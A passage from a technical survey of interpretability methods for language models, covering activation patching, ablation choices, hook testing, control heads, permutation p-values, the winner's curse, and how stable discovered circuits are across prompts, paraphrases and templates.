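*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) was an early test of how much these choices matter. Zhang and Nanda used GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John sentences, whose circuit earlier researchers had worked out. They corrupted each prompt once by adding random noise to the vector representing a key name, as Meng and colleagues had done, and once by swapping that name for the other name in the sentence. They then restored one head at a time and counted it as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect over all heads.

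With probability as the score, swapping names and adding noise each detected 6 of the 13 known heads that Zhang and Nanda list, but not the same six. Swapping names detected three of the four heads that keep the model from repeating the wrong name, while adding noise detected two. With noise, a head in the first layer also appeared harmful, although earlier work had shown that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as hiding the name. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave an average of 58 percent of their attention to the right name. Under noise, they gave 26 percent to the right name and 21 percent to the wrong one.

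The choice of score also affected which heads were detected. One head in layer 11 reliably pushes the model away from the right answer. Under name swapping, logit difference detected this head but probability did not. On the corrupted prompts, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Restoring this head lowered it by 0.022, short of the 0.027 needed for detection.

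For facts like the location of the Eiffel Tower, tested in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping did. These experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters and patched only from the clean run into the corrupted one, so they don't show how much the choices matter in the other direction.

Li and Janson later compared several ways of removing a component on the same sentences. They measured the effect of removing each of the 156 attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small, using KL divergence from the intact model. They then correlated each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from patching in corrupted activations. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

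| Replacement | Average effect | Rank correlation with patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.058 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.041 | 0.83 |
| Output on an unrelated prompt | 0.056 | 0.83 |
| Optimal constant | 0.004 | 0.91 |
| Output on the corrupted prompt | 0.030 | 1 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation must have ranked the heads differently, since one agrees with patching much better than the other. An experimenter who keeps the top few heads from each ranking may therefore study different heads. For the median component, replacement with the optimal constant had 11 percent of the effect of zero ablation and 33 percent of the effect of mean ablation. If Li and Janson's argument is right, the replacement itself causes most of the effect that zero or mean ablation measures for that component.

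In *Thinking Sparks!*, by contrast, mean ablation was the less informative method. In a preliminary experiment, mean-ablating a set of heads linked to reasoning lowered a model's benchmark score from about 60 to about 50, and mean-ablating a comparison set from the base model's circuit lowered it by about as much. The study therefore relies on zero ablation, but treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are missing altogether.

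Other results suggest that the choice between zero and mean ablation often matters little. Li and Subramani removed whole circuits in five models and found a correlation of 0.97 between the falls in accuracy under the two methods, over 180 combinations of model and task pair. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar falls under both methods when five heads that matter for grade-school maths problems are removed from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6 under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, and performance on plain arithmetic fell by 60.2 and 55.4. The differences between the two methods were no larger than the variation between random subsamples of the questions.

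Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, zeroed the one percent of activation values that responded most to a grammatical rule in each of seven models. This lowered accuracy on that rule by an average of 7.6 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for randomly chosen values. The drop was also larger than for random values when they replaced the values with averages instead of zeros.

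All three studies removed groups of components, many of them MLP layers in Li and Subramani's case, and measured the damage by performance on whole benchmarks. Both methods can show similarly large damage from removing a group even if their results differ for particular heads. For a single head, the formula above shows that the methods remove almost the same thing when $\mu$ is close to zero, so their results should agree.

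The experimenter can therefore run a quick check before the main experiment by comparing the size of the chosen head's average output with how much that output varies over the reference prompts. If the average is relatively small, the experimenter can replace the output with either zeros or a common average. If it is large, the experimenter should run both methods in all families. A head that matters in every family when its output is replaced with zeros, but in only two when it is replaced with a common average, is probably supplying something constant, and the report should describe it that way.

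### Putting the families on one scale

Even with the same intervention and score, the raw numbers can be misleading because the intact model does better in some families than in others. Suppose a head produces these results, with logit difference as the score.

| | Facts | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference in the intact model | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Drop when the head is removed | 1.0 | 0.5 |
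| Share of the baseline lost | 25% | 50% |
| Drop when a control head is removed (mean ± standard deviation) | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |
| Distance from the control mean | 3.0 standard deviations | 2.0 standard deviations |

Removing the head has twice as large an effect on facts as on commonsense in raw terms, but the ratio reverses when the effect is measured as a share of the baseline. Measured against the controls, the effect is again larger for facts, but by a smaller margin. The same data could therefore support calling it a fact head or a commonsense head, depending on the scale.

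The raw change in logit difference measures how much the head contributes. A logit difference is a difference between two log-probabilities, so the drop is in nats and means the same at any baseline. A drop of 1.0 divides the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 2.7. The change in probability also depends on the baseline. In the example, removing the head lowers the right answer's share of the two candidates' combined probability from 98 to 95 percent for a typical factual prompt, and from 73 to 62 percent for a typical commonsense one.

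The drop as a share of the baseline measures how much the model relies on the head, but it makes sense only for a score with a meaningful zero. Logit difference qualifies because zero means that the model has no preference. Log-probability doesn't, because zero means certainty, and a drop of 0.4 from a baseline of −0.1 would be a loss of 400 percent. Even with logit difference, a small baseline can inflate the share. A drop of 0.5 from a baseline of 0.2 is 250 percent, which reflects the weak baseline more than the head's effect. The experimenter should therefore divide the average drop by the average baseline, because averaging the shares for individual prompts lets a few prompts with baselines near zero dominate the result.

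Accuracy has a meaningful zero only after the experimenter subtracts chance accuracy. Li and Subramani take the accuracy lost when a circuit is removed, subtract the loss from removing a random control set, and divide by the model's intact accuracy. Gemma 2 2B Instruct, one of their models, answers 57 percent of true-or-false logic problems and 96 percent of two-digit additions correctly. If removing a circuit reduced it to guessing, it would lose 7 points on the logic problems, or 12 percent of its accuracy, but nearly all its accuracy on the additions. Subtracting chance makes this a 100 percent loss in both tasks. However, the denominator for the logic problems is then only 7 points, and with the 200 test prompts per task that Li and Subramani used, the standard error of the accuracy is about 3.5 points, half the denominator.

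For patching, Zhang and Nanda divide the recovered logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 1 means full recovery. When the corrupted prompt is an equally natural prompt with the opposite answer, its logit difference is about as far below zero as the clean one is above it, so the gap is about twice the clean baseline. A change of 1.0 from a baseline of 4 is then about 12.5 percent of the gap, compared with 25 percent of the baseline, so shares from patching and ablation aren't directly comparable.

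The distance between a head's effect and those of the controls shows whether the head stands out from others in the same family. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that removing one head from a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model lowered performance on a reinforcement-learning task by 53.3 points. That was only 1.35 standard deviations beyond the average drop for the 32 heads in that layer (25.9 points, with a standard deviation of 20.4), and three other heads caused larger drops. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the extra drop beyond the average drop from removing equally many random heads in the same layers. This subtracts the general damage and keeps the original units.

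The standard deviation of the controls is a poor unit for comparing effect sizes across families. In a family where many heads matter, the controls vary widely, so the same raw drop equals fewer standard deviations. The controls are better suited to deciding whether the head matters within each family.

A study should report the effect both as a raw change in nats and as a share of the baseline lost, along with the intact model's score for every family. If the effects are similar across families on both scales, the claim of similar size doesn't depend on the choice of scale. If they are similar on only one, the study has to name that scale. "The head contributes about 0.5 nats in each family" and "the model loses about a quarter of its margin in each family" are different findings, and both will rarely be true of the same head when the baselines differ fourfold.

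## Checking the intervention against controls and held-out prompts

A measured drop shows a head's effect only if the code removed that head and nothing else. The drop is evidence that the head is unusual only if removing other heads in the same way does less damage on prompts that weren't used to choose the head. Huang checked both conditions in GPT-2 small, and each check changed a conclusion the experiment would otherwise have supported.

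### Testing the hook

Interpretability code usually intervenes through hooks. A hook is a function that runs when the model's computation reaches a certain point and can overwrite the numbers there. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers at each position. The layer puts the 12 outputs end to end and multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by an output matrix. If $z_h$ stands for head $h$'s 64 numbers and $W_h$ for the part of the matrix that multiplies them, the layer adds

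$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} W_h z_h$$

to the residual stream. Setting $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication removes $W_h z_h$ and nothing else.

Huang was auditing code that zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers after the multiplication, as if the first 64 still belonged to the first head. By then, each number mixes the outputs of all 12 heads. Suppose a layer has two heads that output one number each, 1 and 2, and the matrix turns them into their sum and their difference, 3 and −1. Removing the first head should give 2 and −2. Zeroing the first output number instead gives 0 and −1, which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves part of the first head's in place. The mistake is easy to make because the layer's output has 768 numbers per position both before and after the matrix.

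Huang measured all 144 heads both ways on the same copying prompts. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads by effect size did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 6 layers and 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top fives again had no heads in common. The faulty hook still produces a plausible list of effects, so a researcher could not detect the fault from those results alone.

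Direct tests can show whether the hook works as intended. Using a small GPT-2 model, Huang confirmed that the correct hook zeroed the chosen head's numbers and left every other number entering the matrix unchanged, and that removing the hook restored the original output exactly. For mean ablation, the head's numbers should match the average vector instead of being zero. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes two more tests for code that rewrites the attention computation. The rewritten model's logits should match the unmodified model's (they differed by at most 0.00006 on 48 items), and overwriting a layer's activations with those same activations should change nothing.

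A hook can also fail by doing nothing. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, investigated heads that supposedly carry social bias in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In an early run the hooks had silently detached, and the results looked just like a real finding that the heads didn't matter. Alam then accepted a run's results only if it showed a KL divergence of at least 0.0001 from the intact model and the text changed. That rule suits groups of heads but could reject a single head that has very little effect, so for single heads it is safer to check the values entering the matrix. Alam also found that zeroing heads only at the last position of the prompt removes almost nothing when the model writes a longer answer, so for multi-token answers the hook has to act at every position.

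### Leaving the score room to move

GPT-2 small could solve none of Huang's addition problems, so its accuracy there was at the floor. On copying, its accuracy was 99.5 percent, close to the ceiling. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44 percent. A drop of 0.41 lowers that to about 29 percent, but a word with that probability can easily remain the model's first choice among some 50,000 tokens, in which case accuracy would not change.

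Log-probability can still change when accuracy is near zero, but the change is hard to interpret. On addition, the average log-probability was −7.44, or a probability of about 0.06 percent. The drop after removing one of the five chosen heads may reflect only a weaker general tendency to answer with a number.

Log-probability can also saturate when a model is nearly certain of its answer, a problem that logit difference avoids. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied four models that write out their reasoning before the final answer. The reasoning already contains the answer, so the models gave the final answer a probability above 99.6 percent, and removing a head could hardly change that. The resulting ranking of heads was close to arbitrary below first place. When Mishra used it to decide which heads to delete from two 1.5-billion-parameter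 models, their accuracy was 28 and 32 points lower than with a ranking based on the reasoning itself.

The baseline gate can therefore have an upper limit as well as a lower one. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes an ablation experiment that used only mathematics problems the intact model solved between 10 and 90 percent of the time, so accuracy could move in both directions. A study of several families can do the same if it applies the same band to all of them and reports how many items the band excluded. Dropping easy items from only some families would create a difference between families unrelated to the head.

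### Choosing heads on one half of the prompts

Huang split the 200 copying prompts into two halves before measuring any head, and chose the five heads using the first half, the discovery set. Three were in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11, the last layer. Huang then reported their effect using only the second half, the held-out set. The 144 heads ranked almost identically on the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

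When each item appears in several wordings, all of its wordings have to go in the same set. If "The capital of Japan is" is in the discovery set and a multiple-choice version is in the held-out set, the held-out set repeats a question used to find the head. A stricter split separates whole templates or tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, looked for heads that help models learn a task from examples in the prompt. They used 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to measure the damage from removing them. Four of the 19 were variations of tasks in the original collection, so the separation was incomplete.

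### Drawing the controls

Huang used 1,000 random control sets and 1,000 layer-matched ones, each with five heads. The random sets could include heads from anywhere in the model. The layer-matched sets had the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five, and excluded those five. The heads within a set all had to be different, so that one control head couldn't stand in for several chosen ones. The table gives the results in nats, with the range covering the middle 90 percent of control sets in brackets.

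| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen heads, held-out copying prompts | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random controls | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Layer-matched controls | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Chosen heads, copying effect minus addition effect | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random controls, copying effect minus addition effect | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |

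In both models, intervening on the chosen heads impaired copying more than intervening on any of the 2,000 control sets. This is expected when two halves of the prompts rank the heads almost identically, because the top five on one half will be near the top on the other and will have larger effects than heads drawn from the rest of the list. The comparison confirms that the ranking is reproducible, but not that the five heads form a special group, since every stable ranking has a top five.

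The last two rows are more informative because addition played no part in choosing the heads. In GPT-2 small, 7.8 percent of random sets matched the chosen heads' margin of 0.139. Huang had committed in advance to reporting the result of the rerun with 500 prompts per task. In that rerun, the margin shrank to 0.056 and 27.4 percent of random sets matched it. The heads' effect on copying again exceeded every control, so they clearly matter for copying, but most of the evidence that they matter especially for copying had disappeared. In DistilGPT2, the margin was large and no random set matched it.

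Two features of the design limit both results. Neither model would pass the baseline gate on addition, because neither could solve any of the problems. Huang also compared the margins only with those of heads from all layers, although three of the five heads in each model are in layer 0, where heads often contribute to every task. A layer-matched comparison would have been fairer.

Controls need to match the component on more than its layer. In *Borrowed Geometry*, a head in a 31-billion-parameter model did 2.8 times as much damage as controls with similarly sized activations, but only 1.2 times as much as controls with similarly large weights in the output matrix. Most of the head's apparent importance may therefore come from how strongly it writes to the residual stream.

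One control set is not enough, because results can vary widely between sets. Alam intervened on ten layer-matched sets of ten heads and measured how often the model gave biased answers. In one of the two models, the rate was 76 percent without intervention and between 64 and 100 percent for the nine usable sets, so a conclusion based on a single set would have depended on which one was drawn. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, found an even wider spread in a model that answers questions about images. They made sets of 100 heads attend to the right or the wrong part of a picture and measured the difference in the probability of the correct answer. Individual layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. When they instead stopped the same kinds of sets from attending to the picture, the averages for random sets were within about 0.004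 of zero. The spread of the controls depends on the intervention and the score, so the spread from one experiment can't be assumed for another.

### Computing the p-value

The position of the chosen heads among the controls gives a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the chosen heads were no different from the controls. If $B$ control sets have been drawn and $k$ of them have an effect at least as large as that of the chosen heads, then

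$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

If the chosen heads are nothing special, their effect is one more draw from the same distribution as the controls' effects. It is then equally likely to hold any rank among the $B+1$ values, so the probability that it is in the top $k+1$ is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. In Huang's main comparison, $k$ was 0 and $B$ was 1,000, which gives 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

The simpler fraction $k/B$ understates the p-value and can give zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculated how often it leads to false positives. With 20 controls and a threshold of 0.05, an experimenter using $k/B$ would declare a result significant when at most one control matched it. Under the null hypothesis, this happens in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5 percent, nearly twice the intended rate.

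The number of controls also sets the smallest p-value the experiment can produce: 0.048 with 20 controls, 0.01 with 100 and 0.001 with 1,000. Because Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads, they needed a stricter threshold, so they drew 250 controls for the two strongest sets. More controls also make the p-value less variable. If 5 percent of all possible control sets would match the chosen heads, a sample of 100 will typically contain 1 to 9 that do.

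The number of heads in a layer limits how many same-layer controls a single head can have. In GPT-2 small, each head has 11 others in its layer, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, and no single head can reach 0.05 against its own layer. With 32 heads per layer, the minimum is 1/32, or 0.031. The 100 controls per head in the design described earlier would therefore have to include heads from neighbouring layers. Layer size also limits the controls for large groups. In the experiment from *Thought Anchors*, the 512 removed heads included more than half the heads in some late layers, so the control sets for those layers had to overlap with the heads under test.

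Huang's p-value is one-sided because it counts only controls that did at least as much harm. If a head might help in one family and harm in another, the experimenter should compute the p-value in both directions and double the smaller one.

### Why a chosen head looks weaker elsewhere

Suppose an experimenter measures all 144 heads on one benchmark and picks the one with the largest effect. That head is probably important, but it is also probably one whose measured effect happened to come out too high. Economists documented the same problem in auctions for oil leases and call it the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives its size for the best of $K$ candidates. Leaving aside errors that all candidates share, the measured value of the winner exceeds its true value by an average of

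$$(1-r)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured effects across candidates, and $r$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The factor $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.6 for 144 heads.

Suppose the heads' true effects have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, and each head has the same effect in all four task families. If measurement error also has a standard deviation of 0.05, then $r$ is one half and $\sigma$ is about 0.07. The top head's measured effect will average about 0.19, and its true effect about 0.09. On the other three families the experimenter will measure about 0.09 and may wrongly conclude that the head is specialised for the first benchmark.

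More prompts reduce this error. In Huang's data, the correlation of 0.974 between the two halves suggests that $r$ was about 0.97, so the winner's curse would have inflated the top head's lead over the average head by only about 3 percent.

But the same reasoning applies to real peculiarities of the benchmark, which more prompts don't remove. A head may do well on one benchmark because of the benchmark's wording, answer format or names. If half of the variance among heads' true effects on a benchmark comes from such peculiarities, the top head will lose about half of its lead over the average head on other benchmarks. Huang's five heads had this advantage on copying, and the random controls didn't. Some of their margin of 0.139 over addition would therefore have appeared for the top five heads on almost any task. Choosing five heads on a solvable version of the addition task and testing them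 on copying would show how much of the margin this explains.

The experimenter should leave out the benchmark used to select the head when summarising how consistent the effect is, because including it raises the average effect and makes the effects look more dispersed than they are. If only four families are available and dropping one would leave too few, the experimenter can keep that family but replace its discovery prompts with fresh ones. Fresh prompts remove the chance effects of the original sample, but the head keeps any advantage that comes from features specific to the benchmark, so new templates and a second dataset are better than new items in the old templates. The results should then show the selecting family on a separate line.

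If the experimenter searches all 144 heads for the one with the most even effects across four families, that head's effects will look more even than they are. The experimenter then needs to remeasure them on fresh prompts from all four families.

### Controls for each family

Each family needs its own control distribution, because a random head can do little harm in one family and a lot in another. For the middle 90 percent of Huang's random sets, the difference between a set's effect on copying and its effect on addition ranged from −0.130 to 0.163. Both ends of that range are several times larger in magnitude than the average control effect on copying, 0.029. An addition effect of 0.10 might therefore look exceptional against copying controls even when many random heads do as much damage to addition.

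The controls also have to match the heads under test. Alam selected a second set of heads by a different rule. These heads were in earlier layers than the first set (an average layer of 11.5, compared with 15.8), so Alam did not compare them with the controls drawn for the first set.

Drawing control heads separately for each family also helps when there are only 20 or so controls, because one unlucky draw can't distort all four comparisons in the same direction. But to test whether a head's effect differs between two families more than a random head's does, the experimenter needs the same control heads in both. In a small model, the experimenter can measure every head in every family, which removes the random draw and keeps the controls the same across families.

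Control heads in the first layers need particular care because they process the tokens first and every later layer depends on their output. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) describes a model with 4 layers of 4 heads. Removing any first-layer head from the fully trained model raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats. Partway through training, second-layer heads mattered about a tenth as much as first-layer ones.

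In larger models, the damage from removing random heads is much less even. Mishra removed three random early-layer heads, one at a time, from a 7-billion-parameter model and measured its accuracy on grade-school maths problems. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points for the first head, rose by 1.8 for the second and fell by 45.4 for the third. The average drop is about 15 points, but none of the three heads had an effect close to that. Removing the head that Mishra was testing lowered accuracy by 67 points. With only three controls, Mishra drew no conclusion about that head and recommended using 10 to 20 for each band of layers.

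A head chosen as a harmless control can turn out to be important. *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025) used head 0 of layer 0 as the control for a layer-3 head in GPT-2, and on the single prompt tested, removing the control did more damage than removing the head under test. Head 0 of layer 0 is also one of the five heads that Huang selected in GPT-2 small.

If the chosen head is in one of the first layers, the experimenter should remove each of the other heads in that layer, one at a time, in each family, and report all the effects. The median summarizes them better than the mean, because one essential head can dominate the mean. The p-value depends only on how many heads have an effect at least as large as the chosen head's, so an extreme value can't distort it. A distance in standard deviations is less reliable, because a single head with a 45-point effect inflates the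 standard deviation.

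## How the effect varies with prompts, paraphrases and seeds inside one family

Controls show whether a head's effect stands out on one set of prompts. The measured effect would be somewhat different on another set from the same family, or on the same questions reworded, and the experimenter needs to know how much it varies before comparing families. If a head's effect on factual prompts ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the wording, an effect of 0.4 on arithmetic is not evidence that the effect differs between the two families.

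### What a seed can change

Papers often report that a result is stable over several seeds. A seed starts a random-number generator, so reusing a seed reproduces the same random choices. An ablation or patching experiment can contain at least six kinds of random choice.

| Random choice | What a new seed changes |
|---|---|
| Prompts drawn from a dataset or generator | The names and numbers in the prompts, usually not their wording |
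| Few-shot examples (solved examples placed before the question) | A block of text that may be the same for every prompt in the run |
| Noise used for corruption | The random numbers added to the token vectors in the corrupted run |
| Replacement prompts in resample ablation | The output that takes the head's place |
| Control heads | The comparison group |
| Training run | Every weight in the model |

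When the experimenter fixes all six, the model computes the same logits every time, apart from tiny rounding differences that can arise when a graphics processor adds numbers in a different order. A seed would matter if the model sampled its answer at random, but these experiments compute scores directly from the logits. Five runs with five seeds can therefore give the same result five times, and readers can't interpret "stable over seeds" unless the author says what the seeds changed.

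Using new control heads changes the p-value but not the chosen head's effect. A new training run produces a different model, and Trott found that heads of the same kind can be in different places across models. Neither procedure can be used to measure how much one head's effect varies within one model.

If an experimenter uses one seed to choose four few-shot examples and puts them in front of all 500 questions, the 500 measured effects all share the influence of those particular examples. Adding more questions won't average that influence out. The experimenter has to draw several sets of examples, compute the average effect for each set, and report the spread of those averages.

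### From one prompt to the next

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effects of connections vary when only the prompt changes. Each connection carries one component's output into one later component, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Measuring one connection's effect exactly on one prompt takes two forward passes, or about 65,000 per prompt for the whole model. They made these exact measurements only for GPT-2 small and on two tasks, the Mary-and-John sentences and the sentences about a war, where the model has to complete a later year.

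For each connection they calculated the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of its effect over prompts divided by the absolute value of its mean effect. The CV was often close to 0.5. A connection with that CV and a mean effect of 0.40 typically has an effect between 0.20 and 0.60 on a single prompt.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's effect is volatile and should not be treated as a fixed property. That is fair for a single prompt, and it is a good reason to distrust papers that illustrate a head's role with one example. The volatility matters less for an average over many prompts. With a CV of 0.5 and 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 0.5/√100, or 5 percent of the average, and with 1,000 it falls below 2 percent. Prompts that share a template are not independent, so this calculation does not apply to them.

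They also tested edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that many researchers use because the exact calculation takes so much computation. It multiplies the difference between a connection's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes for a very small change in the activation. This estimates every connection's effect from a few passes, but it assumes that the rate is constant between the two activations. The CV of its estimates was often above 1. The approximate effects had smaller means and standard deviations than the exact ones, but the means shrank by more, which raised the CV.

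This extra variation comes from the method of estimation, and someone who studies individual heads can avoid it. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, and even in a large model, measuring the exact effect of removing one chosen head takes little compute. The figure of 0.5 is harder to apply to whole heads, because a head feeds many connections and its total effect could be more or less steady than the effects of the individual connections.

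### Redrawing the prompts and rewording them

In the main part of the study, Méloux and colleagues looked at whole circuits. They estimated the effect of every connection with an improved version of the approximation, averaged over a dataset, and kept the highest-scoring connections as the circuit for the task. Then they changed the dataset and repeated the procedure. They used three tasks (the two above and subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb) and three models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

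They varied the dataset by bootstrapping it, by drawing new datasets from the same broad distribution, and by paraphrasing the prompts. Each of the 100 bootstrap samples contains as many prompts as the original dataset, drawn from it with replacement, so some prompts repeat and others are missing. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either, so identical circuits score 1.

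The average was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. These averages cover different cases, because Méloux and colleagues considered the agreement prompts too simple to paraphrase. Two of the three bootstrap values for agreement are among the highest in the study. The table leaves out the agreement task, so its columns are comparable.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
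|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

On the same five cases, the result is 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.80 for paraphrasing, a wider gap than the published averages suggest. Méloux and colleagues take this gap as a sign that individual connections vary with the sample while the general mechanism holds when the wording changes.

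That reading is doubtful because a new dataset is also a new sample. If it has as many prompts as the original, its averages should be at least as noisy as those of a bootstrap sample, and the circuits should overlap about as little. They overlap far more, so something else must differ between the procedures.

The quality of the circuits supports the same conclusion. For the ordinary Llama model on the names task, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66 percent of prompts, compared with 15 percent for new datasets and 16 percent for paraphrases. Circuits that fail this often are a poor guide to how the model does the task, however much they overlap.

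Some of the circuits were also tiny. The circuits for the names task in Llama Instruct contained between 3 and 12 connections, depending on the method's settings. With so few connections, a little noise near the cut-off can produce a low index. For example, if two circuits of 7 connections have 5 in common, they contain 9 distinct connections between them, which gives an index of 5/9, or 0.56.

The table therefore gives no good reason to think that wording matters less than sampling. Méloux and colleagues advise repeating the analysis on resampled data and reporting the overlap, and they tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Neither recommendation depends on this comparison.

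The noise used to corrupt prompts is another source of instability. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random numbers to the token vectors, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength, and the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2. Averaging over many noise seeds removes the dependence on any one draw, but not the dependence on noise strength, which the experimenter chooses.

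### When another template gives another circuit

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about wording. They wrote subject-verb agreement prompts in 15 sentence frames, each with a singular and a plural version. They then found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits pairwise. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost nothing across groups.

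Two prompts can both test subject-verb agreement but differ in how far the model has to carry information. "The senators like to watch television shows and" needs a plural verb because of "senators", seven words before the answer. "The teachers the parent" needs a singular verb because of "parent", the word immediately before the answer. The model therefore probably uses different connections for the two prompts.

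The circuits for these two prompts had about 700 and 750 connections and a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones. With only that prompt's own circuit active, the margin was 7 points. With only the first prompt's circuit active, the wrong forms got 22 points more probability than the right ones. Wu and colleagues selected this pair to illustrate the danger of applying one prompt's circuit to another, so it can't show how often doing so reverses the answer.

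Circuits also depended on the template when the comparison was repeated with the names and years tasks and with Pythia-160M. A dozen small models trained on computer code were tested on two other tasks, closing a string with the matching quotation mark and telling "else" from "elif". In these models, the average overlap between circuits from different templates of the same task ranged from 0.21 to 0.45.

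Differences in design explain much of the disagreement with Méloux and colleagues. The starkest result, the two groups that share almost nothing, comes from subject-verb agreement, the one task that Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase. Under the bootstrap, they found the same circuit for agreement in GPT-2 small in all 100 datasets, an index of 1.00. The two findings are compatible, although they concern the same model and nominally the same task, because Méloux and colleagues used simple singular and plural pairs, and resampling them never added a relative clause.

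Averaging can also affect how much circuits vary. Méloux and colleagues computed one circuit for a whole dataset, while Wu and colleagues computed one for each prompt. When a dataset mixes several templates, averaging can merge several mechanisms into one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* gives an extreme example, combining addition problems with an equal number of prompts that place two objects in labelled boxes and ask what one of the boxes holds. A single circuit found on the mixture accounted for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's behaviour on both tasks, although the circuit found on addition alone had been useless for the boxes. Two datasets that mix the same templates in the same proportions could therefore give similar circuits even if each template used a different mechanism.

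Circuits found on a single prompt may be mostly noise, in which case low overlap between them is to be expected. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) provides some evidence that they are noisy. Circuits of 1,000 connections, each found on a single Mary-and-John prompt, recovered on average less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on that prompt. A circuit of the same size found on the whole dataset recovered about 65 percent of the model's performance on that dataset. In one case the method failed to find a good circuit from the prompt itself, but circuits found on paraphrases of the prompt worked well on it. At least for that prompt, the model seems to have handled the different wordings alike, and the circuits seem to have differed because of errors in estimating them.

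Noise can't explain why the prompts form two groups that agree internally, though, because it should lower the overlap within groups as much as between them, and the overlap within groups stayed high. Wu and colleagues also drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from each template and found that a better way of scoring connections made the circuits at least as similar, and often more similar. Better estimates reduce the differences between samples of prompts, but the differences between templates remain.

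The study of data-driven circuit discovery compared circuits for pairs of variants that differ in one respect, such as word order. Each circuit consists of the top 5 percent of connections. Two random sets of that size would on average share 0.25 percent of all connections and together cover 9.75 percent, for a Jaccard index of about 0.03. The median overlap was 0.54 for the 43 pairs in which each circuit also worked on the other variant, 0.55 for the 86 pairs in which only one did, and 0.45 for the 7 in which neither did. All three medians are far above chance, but the first two are nearly the same, so an overlap of about 0.55 does not guarantee that a circuit found on one wording will work on another.

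### Overlap is not the spread of one head's effect

None of these overlap figures measures how much a single component's effect varies. The Jaccard index depends only on which connections pass a cut-off, such as an effect above 0.40, and not on how far they exceed it.

| Connection | Effect, first wording | Effect, second wording | In both circuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.39 | No |
| B | 2.00 | 0.50 | Yes |

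Connection A lowers the overlap even though its effect changed by only 5 percent, while Connection B raises it despite losing three quarters of its effect. The index can therefore be low when effects are steady and high when they are not.

Comparing circuits by their connections also exaggerates how much their components change. A head might pass its output mainly to the MLP layer above it under one wording and directly to the final logits under another. The two circuits would then share none of that head's connections, even though removing the head would hurt performance under both wordings.

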